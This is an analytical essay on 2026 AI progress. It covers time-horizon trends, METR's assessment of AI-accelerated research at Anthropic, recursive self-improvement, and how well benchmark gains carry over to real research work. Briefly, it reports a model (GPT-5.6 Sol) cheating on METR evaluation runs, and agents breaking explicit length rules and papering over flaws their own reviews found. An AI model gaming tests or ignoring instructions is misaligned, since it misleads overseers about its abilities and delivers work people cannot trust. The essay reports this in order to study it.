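A person charges about eight times as much for an eight-hour task as for a one-hour task, but a model's cost rises much faster as tasks approach the limit of its ability. Ord sets the end of the useful range where spending 10% more lengthens the horizon by only 1%. Models with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly costs at that point, and their lowest achievable hourly costs also tended to be higher. Since a model fails half the time at its 50% horizon, GPT-5's $120 per hour comes to about $240 per hour of finished work.

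Ord calls this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially. If they are, practical use will fall further behind METR's trend. He also lists serious weaknesses in the data. The chart includes only a few models, he did not plot costs against release dates, and METR's prices for the OpenAI models may have been several times too high.

A reply from Redwood Research reaches the opposite conclusion. Across successive leading models, the cost of completing a task at the 50% horizon has not risen relative to the cost of a person. Among the tasks that models complete, longer ones cost no more relative to human wages than shorter ones. Even when Redwood capped spending on each task at 1/32 of the human cost, or $3.75 an hour at Ord's wage, time horizons doubled about every three months.

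The spending cap is the most direct test of Ord's worry, because a trend that depended on high spending should have slowed sharply under it. Redwood therefore has the better evidence on the cost of running models. But a model that is cheap to run can be very expensive to develop, so low running costs don't show that developers can keep increasing their spending on training and experiments.

### If growth in compute slows

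The effect of a compute slowdown depends on whether algorithms would keep improving at the same rate. A simple model can show the range of possible effects. In it, time horizons now double every four months, 70% of this progress comes from algorithms (the midpoint of the estimate in *My picture of the present in AI*), and the rest comes from growth in compute. The table shows how long it would then take to get from a 12-hour horizon to a working month of 167 hours.

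| Growth in compute | Algorithms improve at the same rate | Algorithms slow in proportion to compute |
|---|---|---|
| As now | 15 months | 15 months |
| Half as fast | 18 months | 30 months |
| None | 22 months | never |

"Half as fast" means that compute takes twice as long to grow by any given factor, so fourfold growth a year becomes twofold.

A complete halt in compute growth would delay the milestone by only seven months if better algorithms depended solely on talented researchers, but it would stop the trend if they depended entirely on ever larger experiments. The actual effect would probably fall between these two cases, since researchers need both ideas and the compute to test them.

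The model leaves out AI's contribution to research. AI that does much of the researchers' work could make up for slower growth in compute, or speed up progress if compute keeps growing at the same rate. METR had a chance to look for such a speedup at Anthropic in 2026.

### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, putting in the time of about two and a half full-time employees. They interviewed about fifteen people and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment, though Anthropic let METR use its models for free.

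METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3. METR's main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which the company's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

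The estimate includes unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three, which METR calls Models 2, 3 and 4 and which Anthropic finished training between July and October 2026. Their scores helped raise the estimate from the 1.7 that Anthropic published with Haiku 5.5. If the finding is right and Anthropic releases these models, its scores on the public index should also rise faster than its old trend.

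METR is confident that training compute did not cause the acceleration, because Anthropic's use of it was growing every year but no faster than before. METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, though it calls this judgement very uncertain. On the simplest reading, if Anthropic's progress is twice as fast as before, it would still be 1.2 times as fast without AI's contribution. METR thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025 and that AI's share grew later.

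Anthropic's staff reported much larger effects. In informal Slack polls, users of the company's strongest internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that METR considered these answers very weak evidence, because respondents gave them little thought and one person's speed-up is not the same as the whole company's.

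A standard formula shows how large the difference can be. If AI makes a share f of the work s times as fast, and the steps have to follow one another, then

overall speed-up = 1 / (1 − f + f / s).

If AI speeds up only half the work, the overall speed can at most double, even if that half becomes instantaneous. To double the overall speed, a 12-fold speedup would have to apply to about 55% of everything that progress depends on, including waiting for experiments to finish. *My picture of the present in AI* similarly estimates that making engineering 1.6 times as fast speeds up overall AI progress by only 15 to 20%.

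The amount of code is a more objective measure than the polls. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors added eight times as much code per day to its software as in 2021–2024. METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) calculates that coding agents alone must have more than doubled a researcher's effective output. He assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, which is a strong assumption about code written largely by AI. Others at METR disagree with his conclusion.

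Outsiders cannot check most of METR's case. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR says the company removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged that this makes METR's work harder to check. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. He also wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

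METR says much of the removed material had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it. The 80% figure is therefore an informed judgement by people who saw unusually good data, and readers have to decide how far to trust them.

### Other explanations for the speed-up

METR's 95% interval allows for noise in the scores but not for every reasonable way of analysing them. Other analysis choices give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got only 1.4. It gives two possible reasons for the gap. Anthropic's earlier results may have understated its models' abilities, so that some of the later progress was catching up, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'.

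Ord also arrives at 1.4, but his reason is that Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run, and such runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. Luisa Rodriguez, covering the debate for the 80,000 Hours podcast, calls this the strongest objection she has seen. She also reports a reply from the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, who says the test scores were never METR's main reason, only the part Anthropic did not remove. He may be right, but then the argument depends on evidence that neither Ord nor the public can examine. The economist Karthik Tadepalli tried to cast doubt on METR's result using public data and ended up convinced by it.

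The blogger nostalgebraist offers a simpler history in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's models did not speed up then, but they did so by a very similar amount in late 2025. In this account, each company sped up once, rather than the industry's best score speeding up twice, and whichever company was improving faster took the lead. Anthropic's change might therefore be the boost from reinforcement learning, a year later.

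This is a serious alternative to METR's 80%, because it needs no help from AI researchers. Rodriguez argues that a breakthrough or a hiring spree could have started the speed-up but cannot explain why it lasted. But OpenAI's faster pace also lasted, and coding agents were too weak in 2024 to have caused it. METR's best counter-evidence would be a further rise in Anthropic's pace during 2026, since a single late boost would not produce one. It reports signs that some growth rates have recently risen again, but the public can't judge how strong those signs are.

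Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI, questions the claim about compute in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. He points out that METR ruled out only faster growth in *training* compute. Anthropic's AI systems use inference compute to write software, design experiments and produce training data, and every leading company has expanded its inference compute enormously since METR's baseline period. Ball also cites sceptics at OpenAI and Google DeepMind who complain about the removed evidence or suspect that rapidly growing spending on compute explains the results.

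Ball and METR can both be right, because AI can cause the speed-up and still need a great deal of compute. But Ball's point affects how long the speed-up can last. Human researchers cost the same whether or not they have a good idea this month, while thousands of AI agents need chips and electricity for every hour they work. If the extra progress comes from these agents, its pace depends on Anthropic being able to keep paying to run them.

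All these figures describe well-specified tasks, and Naam thinks that OpenAI's internal data show much slower growth on messier work.

### Whether the feedback can sustain itself

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its set of safety commitments, contains a threshold for "dramatically accelerated" progress. The company reaches it when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. In August 2026 Anthropic publicly reported that the speed-up was less than twofold. According to Rodriguez, METR got a factor of 1.97 from the company's private numbers. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the threshold, but agrees with Anthropic that their risk of catastrophe was low.

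Anthropic first told investors that it might be about to meet the threshold and then, according to Rodriguez, that it had met it. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), METR's Ajeya Cotra, who did not work on the project, reached the same view from the public report. She adds that if the acceleration compounds, simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

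The acceleration may not compound even if the pace has doubled, because better AI speeds up research but the next improvement is usually harder to find. If one step of progress takes 12 months and makes research twice as fast, the time later steps take depends on how much more research each one needs than the last.

| Research needed, compared with the previous step | Duration of the first four steps, in months |
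|---|---|
| 1.6 times as much | 12, 9.6, 7.7, 6.1 |
| 2 times as much | 12, 12, 12, 12 |
| 2.5 times as much | 12, 15, 18.8, 23.4 |

In the first row, the steps keep getting shorter, so they would take no more than 60 months in total, however many there were. Some physical limit would stop this before then. In the last row, AI helps just as much, but progress still slows. Rodriguez describes a more extreme possibility in which two years of progress take one year, then six months, then three months, adding up to less than two years.

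METR's measurement shows that research at Anthropic has become faster, but not which row applies. Finding out would require observing how the pace changes over several rounds of improvement, and the best models of October 2026 had barely begun to help build their successors. In July 2026, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham of METR discussed economic models of this feedback in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, where the main question is whether the feedback becomes self-sustaining.

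Forethought examined two obstacles to a feedback loop driven by software improvements alone. A fixed supply of compute limits how many experiments can run at once, and training each new generation of models could take months. Forethought expects both to slow progress but not necessarily to stop the acceleration, because better algorithms also make experiments and training runs faster.

Ball calls it "weak recursion" when a technology helps people make better versions of itself, as railways did by carrying the materials for more railways, and "strong recursion" when a technology plans and builds its successor on its own. He sees plenty of evidence for weak recursion at Anthropic and almost none for strong recursion, since people still seem to choose most of the goals and tasks. METR was also told that AI mainly assists the researchers, but it saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon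 matter more.

The distinction is important for human control over AI but less so for the trend. In the table, the steps get shorter whenever research speeds up more than the problems get harder, whether or not a person chooses the tasks. But people would eventually become the slowest part of the process. If they have to do 10% of the work, the overall speed-up can't exceed tenfold.

### What could bend the line

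METR found no evidence that a shortage of algorithmic ideas, training compute, experiment compute or data would seriously hold Anthropic back in the next 12 months. It is not confident in that assessment, which changed several times as more information arrived. thezvi, who expects very rapid progress, regrets that Anthropic removed the analysis of these limits. Physical supply is less certain over a longer period, because new chip factories, power stations and data centres take years to build, while software can improve in weeks. If research kept accelerating, demand could easily outgrow supply.

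A shortage of good examples could slow progress on work that needs expert judgement much sooner than on coding. Developers can generate practice material indefinitely only for tasks that can be scored automatically, such as coding.

Funding has so far grown quickly enough to sustain the trend. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd calculates that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at a rate of 8-fold a year in early 2026. More revenue pays for more compute, which produces better models to sell.

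But total revenue can accelerate even if no company's revenue does. OpenAI has grown three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. If the faster company starts with 10% of the total and the slower one grows 3.5-fold a year, combined growth is about 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third, because the faster company becomes a larger share of the total. Tenfold growth also can't last long, since two more years of it would take a company from $50 billion in yearly revenue to $5 trillion, about a sixth of the US economy.

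Until revenue covers their costs, developers depend on investors, whose willingness to fund them can change much faster than the supply of chips. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when METR published its assessment, and thezvi's *AI #196* mentions a sharp fall in the market later in November. A single fall has little effect on data centres that are already running, but if capital stayed expensive for a long period, companies would start building fewer of them, and the effect on models might not appear for a year or more.

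Developers or governments could also slow AI down deliberately. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to improve its models more slowly so that safety measures could catch up. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and President Trump opposed it. A company that slows down alone risks losing its lead, so the companies' support for the idea is weak evidence that progress will slow.

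Whether growth pauses or continues at a lower rate matters as much as how long the slowdown lasts. With horizons doubling every four months, a three-month halt would leave them about 40% shorter than without the halt. If growth then resumed at the old rate, every later milestone would come three months late, and a trend line fitted over several years would barely change. If the growth rate halved instead, the delay would keep growing, from four months for a milestone one doubling away to 20 months for one five doublings away.

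Any agreement on pace would need a measure that developers couldn't easily manipulate. In November, OpenAI published figures on how the *perplexity* of its pre-training had improved over time and proposed that other companies do the same. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A value of 10 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Perplexity avoids many of the problems with benchmarks, but it covers only pre-training, so it would miss most of the progress from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning.

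## Do gains on tests carry over to real work?

The November 2026 edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports a sharp rise in the share of tasks from the company's own researchers that its AI agents completed on their own. The work came up while the researchers were building AI models, so nobody had designed the tasks to be easy to score or to suit someone new to the project.

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
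|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

OpenAI described an earlier version of these figures in the September edition of *Research acceleration* (2026). It grouped tasks by the estimated time a person would need and used an AI classifier to judge whether the agent had succeeded. People had stepped in at least once in over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group. Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, notes that OpenAI updated its method for November, so the figures from the two editions do not form a single series.

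In September, OpenAI left out tasks with an uncertain outcome. This probably removed more judgement-based work than routine work, because it is harder to tell whether a research plan was good than whether a program runs. So even data from real work may lean towards tasks that are easy to check.

Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) also reports OpenAI's warning that part of the improvement may come from changes in which tasks researchers hand over. Suppose agents succeed at 70% of easy three-hour tasks and 20% of hard ones. If a tenth of the tasks they are given are easy, their overall success rate is 25%. If researchers learn what agents are good at and raise that share to half, the rate rises to 45%, even though the agents are no better than before.

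The bias could also hide some of the improvement. OpenAI found that its researchers were giving agents longer and more high-level work over time, which would have this effect if those tasks were also harder for their length.

Success varies widely by kind of work. The figures for technical questions and training environments are from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, and the others are from OpenAI's November edition.

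| Kind of work | Completed by agents |
|---|---|
| Monitoring the training of a model | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching a training run | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code for running models and serving them to users | 25% |

Between August and October, the rates for broader categories were 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*.

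The agents did much worse at writing code than at writing messages, even though it is usually easier to check whether code works than whether a message is well written. This counts against the view that agents fail mainly where results are hard to check. The coding tasks may have been longer, or may have required more knowledge of OpenAI's own systems.

### Naam's comparison with the benchmark trend

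Naam estimates that agents at OpenAI reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes, and agents at Google only on tasks of about 9 minutes. Google DeepMind published a chart like OpenAI's when it released Gemini 4 Argon, but the chart covers a single period, so it doesn't show a growth rate.

For comparison, Naam converts scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into benchmark horizons, counting every five points as one doubling of the horizon. He gets 80% horizons of roughly nine hours, 33 times OpenAI's internal figure, and roughly six hours, 41 times Google's.

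Naam raised OpenAI's figure to allow for unclear requests, impossible tasks and faulty tools, and without that adjustment the gap would be even larger. But his benchmark figure is an extrapolation. The last 80% horizon he cites from METR's own chart is four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview. That is 15 times OpenAI's 16 minutes.

METR and OpenAI may also be counting different people's time. METR timed skilled people who were new to the code, and in one small test they took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. If OpenAI's estimates describe how long its own researchers would need, a difference of that size would shrink a 33-fold gap to about two- to sevenfold. Naam accepts that experts may be up to ten times as fast as METR's testers but argues that the gaps are too large for this to explain.

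His more important claim is that the gap is growing. He finds that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than an extrapolation of METR's chart would predict. If he is right, progress on real work follows a much slower trend than progress on tests. A constant gap would matter less, he points out, because even a hundredfold gap is only about seven doublings, and steady exponential growth would soon close it.

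### How one dataset supports both accounts

OpenAI's success rates doubled or nearly tripled in seven months, yet Naam finds slow growth in the company's data. Both can be true because the success rates are for long tasks, while his horizon is for short ones.

METR's formula shows how this works. What follows is only an illustration, because it draws a curve through two groups of tasks. Take the geometric mean of each range as its typical length, which gives 170 minutes for the shorter group and 339 for the longer one. The October log-odds of success are

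ln(0.46 / 0.54) ≈ −0.16 and ln(0.35 / 0.65) ≈ −0.62.

The longer tasks are exactly twice as long, so β, the drop in log-odds per doubling, is about 0.46. Success reaches 50% at 133 minutes, about 0.35 doublings (0.16 / 0.46) below 170 minutes. Reaching 80% requires the log-odds to rise by another 1.39, which takes about three more halvings of task length (1.39 / 0.46) and gives an 80% horizon of 16 minutes.

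The March figures give a steeper curve, with a β of 0.69.

| | March | October | Growth | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 133 minutes | 2.6-fold | 5 months |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3-fold | 19 months |

The 50% horizon grows almost as fast as METR's recent benchmark trend, while the 80% horizon barely grows. Agents improved mainly on long tasks, so their success rate now falls less steeply as tasks get longer. On a 15-minute task, the predicted success rate rises only from 77% to 81%.

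Over the same seven months, a benchmark horizon that doubled every four months would grow 3.4-fold. The gap between tests and real work would therefore widen by about 30% at the 50% level, but 2.6-fold at the 80% level.

The 80% figures are much less reliable than the 50% ones. They apply to tasks about a tenth as long as those in the shorter group, so they depend heavily on the slope of the fitted line. If agents had completed 38% of the four-to-eight-hour tasks in October, the 80% horizon would be 7 minutes, and if they had completed 32%, it would be 28 minutes. Worse results on long tasks would produce a longer horizon only because they make the line through the two points steeper, so the increase would not mean the agents had improved.

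Naam's estimate of 16 minutes matches the October value, but this is weak confirmation because he adjusted it upwards and the illustration includes no such adjustment.

The curve may also have the wrong shape for short tasks. The illustration puts October's success rate on 30-minute tasks at 73%. If OpenAI's work has the same flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes that Nguyen and Fithian found in METR's tasks, success would stay near 73% down to two minutes, and the 80% horizon would be under two minutes. A gain of seven percentage points across the stretch would then raise the horizon to 30 minutes. The horizon could therefore stay the same for a year and then jump, even if the agents improved steadily.

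Some failures have nothing to do with task length. Suppose 15% of requests are too unclear for anyone to fulfil or run into a broken tool. An agent must then succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, but at only 59% of them to reach 50%. Naam tries to correct for such requests and says the uncertainty does not change his conclusions much. Comparing agents with people on the same tasks would be a better check, because people might not reach 80% either. On METR's longer tasks, people failed about half the time.

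### The value of an agent that often fails

OpenAI's researchers act as if agents are extremely useful despite being unreliable. In October, the median researcher's agent use came to $2,400 a day at the company's list prices, up 62% from September. OpenAI didn't pay list prices to run the agents, but they used computing power that could have gone to other work. In separate questions, OpenAI asked 101 research staff how much of their team's headcount or computing power they would give up for three months to keep their best coding agents. The median answers were 40% of headcount or 30% of computing power. Infobae also reports that 27 of 28 researchers in an internal poll preferred the latest internal model to a mid-career human engineer equipped with a model from 2024.

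A simple calculation shows why. If an agent has a probability p of completing a task that would take a person T minutes, delegating the task saves

p × T

minutes on average, before subtracting the time needed to explain the task and check the result. At 46% success, handing over a three-hour task saves 83 minutes. It is worth doing if explaining and checking take less than that.

| Task | Average saving before checking, March | Average saving before checking, October |
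|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | 41 minutes | 83 minutes |
| 6 hours | 47 minutes | 126 minutes |

The six-hour tasks gained most, even though agents still failed at nearly two-thirds of them. An 80% horizon gives no credit for this.

The calculation assumes that a failed attempt is worth nothing and, more riskily, that a person can recognise the failure. TechRadar reports that work that looks finished can need substantial correction, and that agents often require close supervision. If a six-hour task takes two hours to check properly, checking removes almost all of the saving. An 80% or 99% standard makes more sense when nobody will check the work or when a mistake is expensive, so Naam's measure is the better guide to how much work a company could hand over entirely.

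### Code that passes its tests

Software has the advantage that a computer can test it, but passing the tests is only part of what a project needs. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) lists a March 2026 study that found maintainers would not merge many AI-written changes that pass SWE-bench's tests into their projects. Maintainers have to look after the code afterwards, so they may reject a passing fix because it is hard to read, ignores the project's conventions or breaks something the tests do not cover.

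Suppose maintainers accept three-quarters of the changes that pass the tests. If agents improve from passing on 40% of problems to passing on 80%, the share that maintainers accept rises from 30% to 60%. Both shares double, so the test would be a good guide to the rate of progress even though it overstates how many changes are accepted. But even an agent that passed on every problem would have only 75% of its changes accepted, unless the quality of its passing code improved too.

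Experiments with developers measure whether AI saves them time. METR ran a randomised trial in which early-2025 models slowed down experienced open-source developers. Its 2026 update suggests that more recent models make developers materially faster, but METR no longer considers this kind of trial reliable.

METR thinks the true effect in its follow-up was probably larger than the raw data show, partly because some developers now refuse to take part or keep certain tasks out of the trial. They expect AI to speed that work up and do not want to risk having to do it without help. For example, if AI doubled the speed of half of a developer's work and made the other half 10% faster, the average speed-up would be about 1.4. If the developer withheld the tasks that benefit most, the trial would find a speed-up of only 1.1.

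Developers also run several agents at once, which makes the time per task misleading. Someone who finishes four tasks together in two hours has spent half an hour on each, but timing any one of them would give two hours. At OpenAI, two-thirds of researchers ran four or more agents at the same time during their busiest periods.

METR has since tried a design that avoids both difficulties. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR gave every participant the same task, making a model fine-tuning script run faster, and randomly assigned each to use Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Each participant had eight hours of active working time. The Fable 5 group matched the Opus 4.6 group's final results after about 4.4 hours, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

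Participants in this pilot could not avoid a condition they disliked by withholding work. A gain of this size between two models released about four months apart is impressive, and it supports the view that progress on tests helps people in practice. But the pilot covered only one task, and running time is about as easy to measure as any result in research.

The benefit shrinks further between finished code and finished products. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) describes research by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, who found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads.

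If coding made up about 36% of the work behind releases, making it 2.8 times as fast while everything else stayed the same would increase releases by 30%. That share is plausible, so the extra code need not be worthless to explain the result. But tests of coding alone would greatly overstate the effect on what users receive. Downloads are a separate problem, because people have only so much use for new software.

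### Work that needs judgement

OpenAI's GDPval is meant to be closer to ordinary office work. Experts judge the results, so its tasks do not need to be scored automatically. Ethan Mollick's curve for GDPval was at 87% in early March 2026. That month, OpenAI's agents finished 23% of two-to-four-hour research tasks.

These percentages measure different things: GDPval compares a model's work with a person's, while OpenAI counts completed tasks. But the gap between them is so large that the setting probably matters too. A GDPval task comes with instructions and the necessary files. In a real job, people often have to find out what the client wants, notice when a file is out of date, and change the plan after someone objects.

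METR's November 2026 update, by Kinniment and colleagues, included two kinds of task that need more judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI ability, and METR researchers scored the designs. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR (2026) had used a similar set of conceptual arguments two months earlier in its pre-release evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5.

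Newsroom America, summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR staff found none of the AI-designed tests useful. It also quotes METR as rating designs by newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. These statements can both be true only if a design can narrowly meet METR's standard and still not be worth using. The rating is better evidence about progress because it compares two dates. It shows that models have improved at this kind of work, but the gap between "clearly below" and "borderline above" has no fixed size, so nobody can calculate a doubling time from it.

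*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, published by AI as Normal Technology, describes a more demanding test based on real research projects. A team based at Princeton asked the researchers behind two unpublished AI papers to write down their main research questions. The team gave these questions to leading AI agents, along with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing and model use. The original researchers then reviewed the papers the agents produced and rejected both.

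The original results were not online, so the method avoids leaked answers. The reviewers had spent months on the same questions, but they knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Two projects are too few to show how often agents would fail, but the team spent over a hundred hours reading the agents' logs to find out why these attempts failed.

Some of the agents' ideas impressed the reviewers, but the agents dropped them after trying them on poor or artificial data. They also gave up their most ambitious goals within the first day. When their own automated reviews found serious problems, they added caveats to the paper instead of changing their approach. These look like failures of judgement, and it is hard to see how a computer could score such decisions as they are made.

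Other failures were more mundane. The agents used less than half of their budget, stopped hours before the deadline and broke explicit rules about the length of the paper. A computer can easily check for all of these failures, so developers could train models to avoid them. Part of the apparent lack of research judgement may therefore be habits that training can fix.

OpenAI's researchers report a similar mixture. They told the company that agents lack "research taste" and produce low-quality work that needs close review. For GPT-6 Astra, all the central ideas the researchers named came from people. For GPT-6.2 Astra, two months later, pre-training staff said they had developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One said his main idea began to work well only after Codex suggested a change. Staff in post-training and safety monitoring still credited every idea to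 people. These are employees' recollections about their own company's product, but they include examples of an AI contributing to the kind of work it is supposed to do worst.

### A constant lag or a lasting gap

The optimistic explanation is that AI performance on real work lags behind performance on tests by a constant amount of time. Real tasks are messier, so horizons on them are shorter, but those horizons double at the same pace. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, or 20 months at one doubling every four months. This would put OpenAI's agents in October 2026 at roughly the level AI had reached on METR's tests in February 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released that month, had an 80% horizon of somewhere between 9 and 14 minutes on METR's tasks, which is at least consistent with this calculation.

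The pessimistic explanation is that tests and training are both biased towards results that a computer can check. Reinforcement learning would then improve models quickly on such work and slowly on everything else, and the gap would keep growing. Epoch AI found the recent acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where results are easy to check. METR's assessment of Anthropic covers only well-specified tasks, so it does not settle whether this explanation is right.

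The difference has a large effect on forecasts. The next table continues the two-point illustration from October 2026 until horizons reach 167 hours, or one working month.

| Starting point | Doubling time | Reaches 167 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 133 minutes at 50% success | 5 months | mid-2029 |
| 16 minutes at 80% success | 4 months, as in a constant lag | late 2029 |
| 16 minutes at 80% success | 19 months, as in the illustration | 2041 |

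The last date rests on an especially fragile estimate and should not count as a forecast. But it shows that a disagreement about the growth rate on real work shifts the date by more than a decade, while a 33-fold gap at a constant growth rate shifts it by less than two years.

OpenAI's figures for tasks of two to eight hours imply growth at close to the benchmark pace, which supports the constant lag. But part of that growth could come from changes in which tasks were chosen, and all of it is in work whose outcome OpenAI could determine. Naam's evidence for a widening gap is strongest where people need reliability. It is weaker as evidence about ability, because unclear requests and broken tools can hold down an 80% horizon even while the agents improve.

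No comparable growth rate exists for work that depends on judgement. Models have become better at designing tests within a year, which is evidence against a permanent barrier, but they could still be improving much more slowly at such work than at coding. Matt Putz, who worked on METR's November update, expects that it will remain difficult to establish trends on tasks that are hard to check.

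## How well trend extrapolation has forecast AI

Several dated forecasts of AI progress have now come due. The simplest kind needs no judgement beyond the choice of a doubling time. METR put the 50% time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, released on 24 November 2025, at 320 minutes. If horizons double every d months, then m months later the best model should have a horizon of

320 minutes × 2^(m / d).

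By the end of 2026, 13.2 months after that release, a doubling time of seven months gives a time horizon of about 20 hours, and a doubling time of four months gives about 53 hours. METR's estimates during 2026 provide an interim check on both forecasts.

| Date | 7-month doubling | 4-month doubling | METR's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | 6.8 hours | 8.1 hours | 12 hours (Claude Opus 4.6) |
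| May 2026 | 9 hours | 14 hours | at least 16 hours (Claude Mythos Preview) |
| June 2026 | 11 hours | 18 hours | 11, 71 or over 270 hours (GPT-5.6 Sol) |

By May the best model was ahead of both forecasts. The June estimates don't show which forecast is more accurate, because those estimates depend on how METR scores the runs in which Sol cheated.

For later models, Naam reproduces a chart by Benjamin Todd, who used Anthropic's internal capability index to estimate indirectly that the most powerful available models could do tasks of 30 to 40 hours. If that was right for late November, horizons had doubled every 4.1 to 4.8 months since Opus 4.5. But the starting value was also uncertain, with METR's interval for Opus 4.5 running from 2.8 to 12.2 hours. This gives a range of 10 to 45 hours for the slow forecast for the end of 2026 and 28 to 120 hours for the fast one, so Todd's estimate fits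 both.

METR published its original estimate of a seven-month doubling time in March 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of about an hour. Opus 4.6 was released just over 11 months after Sonnet, and the trend predicted a horizon of 3.1 hours for it. METR estimated 12 hours, with the lower end of its interval above five. The trend's prediction was therefore too low by a factor of about four, while a forecast of no progress would have been too low by a factor of about 12.

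METR had also noted that the doubling time might have fallen to between three and five months in 2024, although only six data points supported this (*METR Time Horizons*). Extrapolating at those rates gives 5 to 14 hours, which includes the result. The method worked well with these faster rates, but in March 2025 nobody could be sure which growth rate was right.

Extrapolation has done better on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The average growth that Ho and colleagues reported in 2025 converts to about 12.7 points a year. Extrapolating at that rate from GPT-5's score of 150 in August 2025 gives about 164 for September 2026. GPT-6 Astra scored 167, so the forecast was about three months behind, although Epoch had added benchmarks in the meantime.

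### Schrittwieser's working day

In September 2025, Julian Schrittwieser forecast that models would work autonomously for full eight-hour days by mid-2026. Models reached that length at 50% reliability in February 2026. At 80% reliability, they were still short of eight hours in the spring, when Mythos Preview reached about four.

Results from real work are less favourable. In October, OpenAI's agents completed 35% of research tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Schrittwieser was therefore right about the chart he used, but the agents could not reliably do "a full working day" of real research work.

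He also predicted that at least one model would match human experts across many industries by the end of 2026. Models were already close to that level in early 2026 on GDPval, his source for this forecast. Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* None met Epoch's standard for an employee, not even the two that scored highest on its index. One research institute can't represent many industries, but its work is the kind that should suit these models.

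### Cotra's two forecasts for the end of 2026

On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra gave 24 hours as her median for the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year, with a 20% chance of under about 15 hours and a 20% chance of over about 40. By early March, after Opus 4.6, she thought this forecast was much too conservative and guessed over 100 hours.

Her account of the first forecast shows that it depended heavily on which years she extrapolated from. She started from a horizon of about five hours.

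| Basis for the growth rate | Doubling time | Forecast for the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 212 days | 16 hours |
| Rule of thumb | 6 months | 20 hours |
| Since 2024 | 118 days | 43 hours |
| 2025 only | 3.5 months | 54 hours |

Cotra used the rule of thumb and added a little in case progress had sped up, but even her 80th percentile was below the forecast from the trend since 2024. She concluded that she would probably have done better to extrapolate from the previous year alone. That would have helped in 2026, but one unusual model can distort a single year's trend more easily than a longer one.

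She didn't take the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 literally. She was more impressed that, of METR's 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, it had solved 14 at least once and four in all six attempts. Going from 12 hours in February to 100 by the end of December requires doubling about every three and a half months, which is the pace of 2025.

If Todd's estimate of 30 to 40 hours is right, the outcome will probably be closer to Cotra's first forecast than to her second. She may have been right that progress was fast but changed her forecast too much. But Todd's figure is a conversion from an index, and Cotra warned that METR might not be able to build tasks to measure the true horizon by the end of the year.

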